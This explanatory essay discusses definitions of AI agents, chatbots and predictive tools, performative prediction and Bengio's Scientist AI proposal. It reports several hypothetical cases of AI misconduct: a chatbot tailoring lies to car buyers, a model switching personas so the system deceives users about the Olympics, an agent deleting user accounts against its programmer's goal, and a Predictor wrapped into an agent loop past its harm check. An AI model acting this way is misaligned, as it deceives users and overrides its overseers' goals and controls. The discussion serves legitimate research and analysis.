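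If the programmer turned the approval requests back on, only the first answer would clearly change. The agent would still choose its means and learn about the project, and the programmer would still set the goal. The agent could still count as automated in ISO/IEC's sense, because the definition refers to "specified conditions" and the agent can run without intervention under a different setting.

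Russell and Norvig's test is difficult to apply because most of the agent's knowledge comes from training. Its developers did not write that knowledge down, but the agent did not acquire it from its own percepts on this project either. It seems best to treat it as prior knowledge, since the agent has it before the task begins and it may be wrong for this website. The test is then whether the agent can correct it. If the agent expects a command that this project has renamed, it reads the error message and looks for the new name. The dung beetle cannot make this kind of correction. But the agent's parameters stay the same, so it may make the same mistake on the next task unless the software has saved a note.

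Whether an agent sets its own goals depends on whether subgoals count. Luck and d'Inverno write that software agents' autonomy depends on their ability to work independently of their users and to modify their goals according to circumstances. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to stop unwanted logouts on a website. If the agent plans to rewrite the login code, then discovers that the server's clock is wrong and corrects that instead, it has changed a subgoal but is still pursuing the programmer's goal, so this is only executive autonomy. If it decided that the website would be better without user accounts and deleted them, it would have replaced the programmer's goal. If nobody could stop it, the agent would then come close to meeting ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy, though the programmer would probably consider this a malfunction.

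## Agents and generative models that answer prompts

A coding agent and a chatbot without tools may run on the same language model, but most developers would call only the first an agent because the software around the model is different.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives every possible next token a probability. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as

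P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that after "Your order has" the model gives "shipped" a probability of 0.6, and that after "shipped" it gives "today" a probability of 0.5. The chance of getting "shipped today" is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Longer replies come about in the same way, one token at a time.

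This calculation does not require the output to answer the input. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. Instead of a poem, the model produced the closing lines of a programmer's notebook file, as if the sentence had come from inside one.

To make a chatbot, developers put the model inside software that alternates the user's text with the model's. They supply an opening text that sets up a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, so that a helpful reply becomes a likely continuation. One system from 2021 used fourteen sample conversations for this purpose. Developers now also train the model further, which makes the replies they want more likely.

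Such a chatbot can draw only on its parameters and the text in its prompt. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that names France as world champions because its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. An online shop's chatbot has the same problem with every new order, because its training data cannot include what a customer bought yesterday.

### From a model to an agent

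Turning a language model into an agent takes four additions: tools, an action loop, stored state and a stopping rule. In simplified form, the resulting program is short:

```
record = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat at most N times:
    output = sample(model, record)
    record = record + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
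    result = run(tool call)
    record = record + result
stop and report that the limit was reached
```

The "sample" line is the token-by-token process described above, and the "run" line is ordinary code in the harness. In Codex, as Bolin shows, each tool call has an identifier, and the harness attaches the same identifier to the result to keep the two matched in the record.

The record is the stored state, and its length soon matters because Codex resends all of it at every step. If the first prompt has L tokens and each step adds k more, then n steps send nL + kn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. With L = 5,000, k = 1,000 and n = 100, the total is 5.45 million tokens, although the last prompt has only 104,000. Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier work on the unchanged part of a prompt, which keeps the computation needed to run the model from growing with the square of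 the number of steps. Changing the list of tools partway through removes this saving.

An agent can also keep state outside the record. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes agents that write notes to a file and read them back after the harness has cleared or shortened the record. An agent playing Pokémon used such notes to track its progress over thousands of steps, including how many levels one of its creatures had gained towards a target.

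OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) lists common conditions for ending an agent's loop: the model replies without a tool call, it calls a tool reserved for the final output, an error occurs, or the loop reaches its maximum number of turns. Without that maximum, a model that kept producing tool calls would never stop.

The guide illustrates the loop with a question asking for the capital of the USA. A model can answer this without calling a tool, so the loop ends on its first pass, and an observer could not tell the run from a chatbot's. "Agent" in this sense therefore describes what a system can do, which may not show in a particular run.

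These additions do not guarantee a competent agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, attributes much of current agents' ability to how developers now train the models themselves, with rewards for multi-step work that a computer can check.

### One request, handled twice

The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) uses an example from customer service to explain the difference between generative systems and agents. A generative system answers a question about the status of an order, while an agent works with other software to process a return.

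In the generative version, the shop's software finds the order number, fetches the order details and puts them in the prompt along with the customer's message. The model writes that the kettle was delivered on Monday and that the customer can fill in the returns form on the website. The shop's records stay the same, and the customer still has to fill in the form.

In the agent version, the same model has tools for looking up orders, searching the shop's policies, starting returns and paying refunds. The work might go like this:

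1. The model calls the order tool, and the result shows that the kettle cost £40 and arrived on Monday.
2. It searches the returns policy, which requires a photograph of any damage.
3. It writes to the customer to ask for one. This output contains no tool call, so the loop stops until the customer replies.
4. With the photograph in the record, it calls the returns tool, which creates a postage label.
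5. It calls the refund tool, which reports an error because the customer's card has expired.
6. It searches the policy again, finds that the shop can offer store credit, and asks whether the customer would accept it.
7. The customer agrees, and the model issues the credit and confirms the return.

In steps 5 and 6, the loop added the error message to the model's next input, so nobody at the shop had to write a rule for expired cards.

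GAO says that agents, unlike generative AI, "can interact with their environment". But GAO also counts the text a customer types as data that an agent collects from its environment, which is hard to reconcile with this distinction because the generative system receives the same text. The generative system's reply also depended on a look-up in the shop's database, although a programmer had arranged that look-up in advance.

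GAO is more convincing when it says that agents make and adjust plans if the user has not specified the necessary actions. The agent in the example both chose its steps and changed the shop's records, but a system can do one without the other. An online returns form can trigger a refund without choosing any steps, while a research agent may choose hundreds of searches and never change any records.

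### The developers' criteria

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents, according to what determines their steps. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", whereas in an agent the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. The basic component of both is a language model with access to search, tools and memory.

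Some of Anthropic's workflows are simple chains, in which one call to a model writes an outline, a program checks it and another call writes the document. Two others are harder to tell from agents:

- **Orchestrator and workers:** a central model divides a task into parts and passes them to other models. In a programming task, it might work out which files need changing.
- **Evaluator and optimiser:** one model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic suggests this for literary translation.

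Anthropic classes both as workflows, even though the first lets a model choose the subtasks and the second contains a loop. This is probably because a programmer still fixed the overall pattern of dividing and combining, or of drafting and criticising. If so, the boundary between workflows and agents depends on how much of the process the programmer fixed, and two engineers could reasonably classify the orchestrator differently.

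By September 2025, Anthropic had come to prefer a shorter definition of agents: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the word, heard almost the same phrase from an Anthropic employee in May 2025. Willison has settled on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The shorter wording is easier to remember and check, but it no longer mentions predefined paths. Suppose a script makes a model search ten news sites in a fixed order and add each result to a summary. That is a model using tools in a loop, and only the word "autonomously", which Willison's version omits, could exclude it.

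OpenAI's guide does not count an application as an agent if it contains a language model but does not use it to control the workflow. Its examples are sentiment classifiers (which label text as, say, positive or negative) and simple chatbots. OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, so its agents carry out workflows, while Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows. Despite this difference in terms, the two companies would classify most systems alike. OpenAI adds that an agent should recognise when the work is complete, and be able to stop and return control to the user if something fails.

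OpenAI has not always been so precise. In its tutorial *Building agents*, OpenAI says that if a chatbot only answers questions, "you can't really call it an agent". But Willison also quotes an OpenAI press pack from October 2025 that defines an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". This definition mentions neither a model nor a loop, so a payroll program that starts itself would satisfy it.

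For their purposes, Reid and colleagues count a system as an AI agent only if it repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. GAO's "sense, process, act" leaves out the return of results to the system, an omission that critics have also found in other official texts. The loop alone cannot define a language-model agent, however, since Reid and colleagues say that chess engines and rule-based automation have one too.

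### Whether a chatbot is already an agent

All of these criteria are stricter than the perceive-and-act definition, under which there is a good argument that a chatbot without tools was an agent from the start. Researchers at DeepMind used the word this way before ChatGPT existed. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, apply the term "language agents" to machine-learning systems whose only possible actions are to produce text, and they include large language models such as GPT-3. The argument has four steps:

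1. A chatbot takes its input from the user, so the user is part of its environment.
2. The user reads the chatbot's replies and may be affected by them, so a reply is an action on that environment.
3. The user's next message depends on the last reply, so the chatbot's actions change its later input.
4. The chatbot therefore perceives and acts, and it also meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition.

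The second step is hard to deny, since text alone misled Air Canada's customer about a discount. An example from Shanahan and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can do more than react. They imagine a malicious person prompting one to sell used cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. The chatbot should get each buyer to reveal this, then lie to A only about the age and to B only about the mileage. The chatbot has no tools, but it gathers information and adapts its behaviour to reach a goal.

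One objection is that if the argument makes a chatbot an agent, it also makes an automated telephone menu one. The caller is the menu's environment, the options it reads out affect which key the caller presses, and that key press is the input that determines the next list of options. The used-car chatbot differs from the menu because it adjusts its lies to what each buyer knows, but that is a reason to require goal-directed behaviour, which the four steps do not mention.

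Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to be the source of its own interactions, which counts against a chatbot because it only replies. Waiting for a turn does not alone disqualify a chatbot, since someone playing chess by post also waits for the next letter. But the chess player could write an extra letter to ask why the opponent was taking so long, while the chatbot cannot send a message unprompted. It also cannot find out whether its advice worked unless the user comes back and reports.

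They also object that a language model's own activity does not directly affect the model. This is less true of the chatbot as a system, because its earlier replies stay in the record and influence later ones. The same holds for a coding agent, so this objection does not distinguish agents from chatbots.

When a model writes a single reply, each token it produces becomes part of its next input without passing through an environment. In a more ambitious version of the argument, this counts as feedback, but by that standard any program that stored a number and read it back would also meet the feedback condition.

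The four-step argument succeeds under the perceive-and-act definition, but that definition also counts telephone menus as agents. The argument does not refute OpenAI and Anthropic, which use "agent" more narrowly. In the systems they call agents, software carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result, whereas in a conversation with a chatbot the user has to do any such work.

Even this difference can become slight. Suppose a user's internet connection fails, and a chatbot on the user's phone suggests restarting the router. The user does so and types in which lights have come on, the chatbot suggests checking a cable, and they continue until the connection works. The model chooses each step based on the last result, as a coding agent's model does, but a person carries out the steps instead of tools. Whether the model "controls the workflow" depends on how readily the user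 follows its suggestions. Since the user can decline any of them, this resembles an agent that needs approval for every action.

### Four borderline cases

The table compares four systems under Anthropic's 2024 distinction and under the definition of autonomy as acting without human intervention.

| System | Who determines the steps? | Agent under Anthropic's 2024 distinction? | Acts without human intervention? |
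|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that runs one search | The model, within a limit of one search | Doubtful | No |
| Fixed workflow that writes an advertisement and translates it | A programmer | No | Yes, once started |
| Scheduled summariser of overnight emails | A programmer | No | Yes |
| Research assistant that pauses for approval | The model | Yes | Only between pauses |

It is doubtful whether the search chatbot counts as an agent, because a single search can come about in different ways. If the software searches for the user's exact words before every reply, the programmer chose that step. If the model decides whether to search and writes the query, it has some control, but Anthropic treats that ability as part of its basic component. A practical test is whether the model can try different words when a search finds nothing. If it can, it is in an action loop, even if one search is usually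 enough. A strict limit of one search would leave the model able only to report the failure, and would also keep the chatbot out of the index by Staufer and colleagues, who required at least three tool calls.

The fixed workflow comes from Anthropic's examples, and excluding it seems right, since no result can change the order of its steps. But a workflow can still be riskier than an agent. A workflow that sorted customers' messages and automatically paid every refund request under £50 could lose a shop a lot of money, while an agent that could only read public web pages would have less opportunity to do harm. OpenAI's guide recommends rating the risk of each tool by whether it can change data, whether anyone can reverse the change, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A developer could rate the tools in a workflow the same way.

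The two definitions give opposite results for the summariser and the research assistant. Each morning at seven, the summariser collects the night's emails, passes them to a model and sends its owner the summary. Nobody intervenes, but the model chooses only the wording. The research assistant decides what to search for and which leads to follow, but waits for permission before opening a paid database.

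Developers have generally counted systems that ask for permission as agents. OpenAI called Operator, a browser-using system released in January 2025, its first agent, although Willison noted at the time that it frequently asked users for confirmation. Anthropic likewise describes agents as pausing for human feedback at checkpoints. Reid and colleagues treat approval checkpoints as a way to adjust an agent's autonomy, and scales that grade approval levels also treat an agent that asks permission as less autonomous but still an agent.

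### The model, the system or the character

The agent that gave the shop's customer store credit for the kettle could have been the language model, the whole system, or the polite assistant whose words the customer read. Shanahan and colleagues take the third possibility seriously. They compare a language model to a simulator that can produce endlessly many characters. They use "simulator" to mean the model together with a user interface and the software that samples tokens from the model, and they hold that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. The chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act for itself", though it can play a character who does.

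Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot does not commit to one character in advance, using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it cannot have settled on one at the start. They suggest that a conversation gradually narrows down a range of possible characters in the same way. They also point out that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing its choice in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write reasoning before they reply.

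Their account concerns models before the further training that makes them helpful, and they say this training may blur the line between simulator and character. They also concede that the distinction matters less once a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, since a user it tricks into sending real money is harmed even if it was only playing a role.

Marks and colleagues take up the question for models that have had the further training. They argue that such training refines one particular character, which they call the Assistant, and they ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency", meaning the source of any goal-directed behaviour. They describe a range of possible answers:

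- **The model has goals of its own.** It plays the Assistant as a mask and could in principle drop it.
- **A simple mechanism chooses between characters.** Training to keep users engaged, for example, might produce a mechanism that switches characters whenever a user seems bored, even if no character wants to be engaging.
- **All the goals belong to the character.** The model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs.

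The unwritten poem about cats is evidence against the first answer in its strong form, since a model with firm goals of its own would presumably show them outside conversations too. Another of their experiments is evidence against the view that a trained model merely predicts text. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model prefers, if a coin landed heads, and the task of planning to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text instead of replying to it. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the message, which also varied which side of the coin went with which task, the trained model gave more probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. The same model before the further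 training typically gave each side about half the probability.

The result shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. It does not show whether the model itself has acquired those preferences or the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters the model simulates. Marks and colleagues say their evidence gives little reason to favor either explanation.

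In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that users of language models talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these quasi-agents with virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, two customers who wrote to the shop at the same time would be dealing with two quasi-agents, even though the same model served both.

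Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that the search for a physical location is a dead end. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users, and doubts that ELIZA differs from a language model only in degree. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the philosopher Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may help produce one conversation, so no single entity with a mind corresponds to the character. They answer that characters are real patterns in the shared space of the conversation and need not be located in any one model.

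For the narrower question of what counts as an AI agent, Sun and colleagues' answer, the whole system, works best. If the shop replaced its language model with another company's between creating the postage label and paying the refund, the new model could continue the return from the record, using the same tools. If the shop instead kept the model and removed the refund tool, the Assistant could still promise the customer £40, but nothing in the system could pay it.

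The character still helps predict what a system will do, but Marks and colleagues describe a case where it would not be enough. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob does not know the results and nobody asks Alice, so neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives its users.

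## Agents and predictive tools

Predictive tools seem easy to tell from agents because they stop at the forecast. A credit-scoring model, for example, produces a number, and nothing happens to the applicant until someone or something acts on it. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard defines a prediction as the "primary output of an AI system" when the system receives data or information, and notes that recommendations, decisions and actions can follow.

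A prediction in this sense does not have to be about the future. The standard's examples include translating a text, creating an image and diagnosing a past power failure. A chatbot's reply is therefore a prediction, just as a credit score is. The term fits language models, which work by predicting the next token.

### From prediction to action

The table shows how three systems go from prediction to action. The recommender suggests videos on a website, and the trading program buys and sells shares within fractions of a second.

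| System | Prediction | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | How likely the applicant is to repay | A loan officer approves or refuses the loan | The bank pays out the money or sends a refusal |
| Recommender | How likely the viewer is to watch each video | Software picks the ten highest-scoring videos | The website displays them |
| Trading program | Where the price will be in a moment | Software compares the expected gain with the cost of trading | The program sends an order to the exchange |

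The perceive-and-act definition covers even a program that only makes predictions, because it counts any output as an action on whoever receives it. Franklin and Graesser's definition applies only if the output affects the program's later input. A large order from the trading program moves the price that the program reads next, and a viewer's clicks on the recommender's suggestions affect what it suggests later. The credit-scoring model normally gets no such feedback.

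Under the autonomy definition, a predictive tool is an agent if its predictions are acted on without a person's approval. A loan officer decides whether to act on the loan model's prediction, but nobody approves each list of videos or each trade, so only the recommender and the trading program qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably call none of the three an agent, because no language model chooses the steps.

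Systems that produce the same kind of output can differ in how goal-directed they are. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, mentions that YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the viewer's next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. Both recommenders produce a list of videos, but the second is rewarded during training for the results of its choices, so there is more reason to say that it pursues a goal.

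### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the boundary between prediction and decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

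The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the CJEU had never interpreted the article before.

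The court divided the article into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's computers calculated the score from personal data, and nobody disputed that this was "profiling", which the article expressly covers.
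3. **The decision must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

The second condition is easy to meet only because, under the first, the score itself counts as the decision. If the decision were the bank's refusal, a loan officer's involvement might mean that it was not solely automated. With the score as the decision, what the loan officer does afterwards matters only as evidence of how much the score affects people.

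The court read the article this way mainly so that applicants could get an explanation of their scores. Article 22 comes with a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The ruling is persuasive as a way of protecting applicants, but it makes the status of a score depend on what other organisations do with it. If banks began to overrule low scores regularly, the same calculation might no longer count as a decision, even if SCHUFA changed nothing. A score counts as a decision only if lenders draw "strongly" on it, and the court did not say how strongly. The court also did not call the scoring system an agent. It held SCHUFA responsible for a decision that its software makes, and it did not need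 to settle whether the software acts to do so.

MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* lists three matters in OQ's case that the CJEU left to the German court: whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, whether one of the exceptions to Article 22 applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for using it. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts about the German law on scoring, because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the main consequence for the industry is that credit agencies, as well as lenders, now have to comply with Article 22.

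### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A score can also affect the borrower's behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. If police send more patrols to a street where a model predicts burglaries, the patrols may deter the burglars and make the forecast wrong.

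In ordinary machine learning, a developer fits a model to data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

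This leads to two ideas of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged.

Their paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas work for borrowers. Let X be +1 for applicants who have missed payments in the past and −1 for everyone else. The model predicts that an applicant will pay late with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is

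½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of the applicant's history and ε is how strongly the prediction itself affects late payment, for instance through the interest rate. Suppose both are 0.2. Before the bank uses any scores, 70 per cent of applicants with missed payments pay late again. A model fitted to those records has θ = 0.2 and correctly predicts 70 per cent. But the bank then charges these applicants more, and 74 per cent of them pay late. The next model has θ = 0.24 and predicts 74 per cent, and this higher prediction raises the true figure again.

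| Model | Predicted late payers among those with missed payments | Actual late payers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable, θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates these applicants' risk by more than six percentage points and still has the lowest error. The exaggeration causes more of them to pay late, which makes the outcome less uncertain and so easier to predict. Among applicants with clean records, the share who pay late falls from 30 per cent to 23.3 per cent.

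In a later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning from steering. In the example, retraining the model until its forecasts match the outcomes is learning, while the exaggerated forecast also steers the borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. This power depends partly on the platform's position, since a small lender that raised its rates might lose the customers.

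Retraining does not always converge as it does here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model if the error function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Without these conditions, it may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for the broad class of algorithms whose long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. It gives recommender systems as a natural example, since each new version learns from viewers whom earlier versions influenced.

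Performativity weakens the argument that a system is a mere tool because it only makes forecasts. The bank's model sends no orders and opens no files, yet its forecasts change how many people pay late. This effect alone doesn't make it an agent, since a faulty thermometer that led a nurse to give the wrong drug would then be one too. Training the model to reduce its error after deployment is a better reason to speak of agency, because such training can favour forecasts that change outcomes in ways that reduce the error.

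### The proposal to keep AI a tool

Some researchers have hoped to get the benefits of very capable AI without building agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an influential version of this idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the charity assumed powerful AI would be an agent and neglected the possibility of building it as a tool instead.

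His example is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can follow, change or ignore. Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two instructions:

1. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data.
2. The tool shows the user this action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out.

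Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and choose the tool's version of the second. IBM's Watson, for instance, gave spoken answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. He also distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an AI with goals that people confine and question. Unlike a tool, an oracle might have a goal that deceiving its users would serve. He argued that a very intelligent tool could help people work out how to build agents safely.

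Under this distinction, a predictive tool stops just before the step where an agent would act. Google Maps leaves the driver in charge of the car, but its advice still has effects. Gwern points out that huge numbers of drivers follow the directions, which changes the traffic and can make driving in an area much worse. Perdomo and colleagues likewise list traffic forecasts among performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

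A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a related worry about plans too complicated for anyone to understand. A driver can tell whether a route leads to the right town, but someone who followed a long plan without knowing the reason for each step would be serving whatever purpose the plan had. Karnofsky's tool would output an explanation of its reasoning, but this helps only if the explanation is short enough to follow and includes the important drawbacks.

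### The reply that agents will win

Gwern's essay makes two arguments that people will not be content with tools. The economic one is that waiting for a person is slow and expensive. Amdahl's law limits how much faster a process can get when only one part of it speeds up. If human checks take up half of a trading system's time, a better program can at most double the system's speed. If they take up a tenth, the limit is ten times. A firm can avoid this limit by removing the checks.

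People also contribute less as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks. Customers also usually want the result rather than advice, just as someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination.

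A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described the same pressure. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Coding assistants have developed in a similar way, from suggesting lines of code to editing and testing whole projects.

The second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own training examples learns faster than one that learns from whatever it is given. If it has 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it can ask for more photographs of cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it does at least as well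 as a tool, and better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Many of the "actions" in the second argument take place inside the computer, such as concentrating on part of an image or deciding how long to calculate. Karnofsky's tool could do all of these, and could play millions of games against itself, without carrying out any plan in the outside world. The proof also compares only how well the systems perform and leaves out the harm an agent might do while learning, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring tools.

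The economic argument explains why a developer who chooses to build only tools cannot expect competitors to do the same, but it does not show that tools will disappear. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. His further reading includes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialised tools will win economically.

### Scientist AI

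The most developed recent plan for a capable system without agency comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, rest agency on three "pillars":

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move, may be very intelligent and yet have none.
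- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
- **Intelligence** covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to pose the dangers it describes, including loss of human control, so removing one would prevent most of those dangers. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and it can only report probabilities.

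The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and weights each by its fit and simplicity. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, an inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Unlike a language model, which learns how people write, the system estimates whether statements are true.

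Small choices in training can determine whether a system has a goal in this sense. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but that one trained to put twice as much weight on one class has a preference. By that standard, a bank that counted each missed default twice in training would give its credit-scoring model a goal. This seems a very weak kind of goal, but an engineer can look for it.

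They also propose asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, as a remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts. In the borrower example, it would report 70 per cent, the figure if the score had no effect. This removes any advantage in exaggerating. But if the bank then used the forecast to set interest rates, 74 per cent would pay late, so the forecast, though correct for the imagined world, would be too low for the real one.

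### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a formal argument about the Predictor, the part that makes predictions. The argument depends mainly on two requirements. The first is that the system must record most texts as "someone claimed x", with the source and date, rather than as the plain fact x. The system then treats a statement of someone's desires as evidence about that person, not as an example to copy.

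The second requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers adjust the Predictor only to fit its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out the optimal model in the borrower example, because that model's advantage comes entirely from its effect on borrowers. It also seems to rule out ordinary retraining by the bank, because earlier scores influenced the loans in the new records. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training does not select those answers for their effects.

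Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would increase the odds of a specified harm compared with staying silent. If the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, is above a set limit, the system withholds the answer. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent is an increase of about 0.7 in natural logarithms.

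The main theorem is that, under the paper's assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past the safety check. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours them.

The theorem depends on those assumptions, and the method for labelling claims and facts is not yet a finished algorithm. The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data do not reveal. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by Bengio's non-profit LawZero, calls the paper a formal case, not an absolute guarantee, and says the paper proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

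### Objections to Scientist AI

Gwern raises a difficulty for any system that learns by prediction alone. The language model GPT-3 learned only to predict text, yet it could convincingly play the part of an agent because people who pursue goals had written much of that text. The 2026 paper's separation of claims from facts directly addresses this difficulty, but it has to be applied to a vast amount of writing in which people rarely distinguish the two.

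Another objection, which Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper, is that anyone could turn the Predictor into an agent. A user could build an action loop with the Predictor in place of the language model by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out each answer, and feeding the results into the next question. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but add that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties.

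*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the proposal "fails to think through the consequences of success". This criticism has some merit, because a very accurate predictor would be valuable to the people who want to build a powerful agent. The economic pressure that Gwern describes would then also apply to the Predictor.
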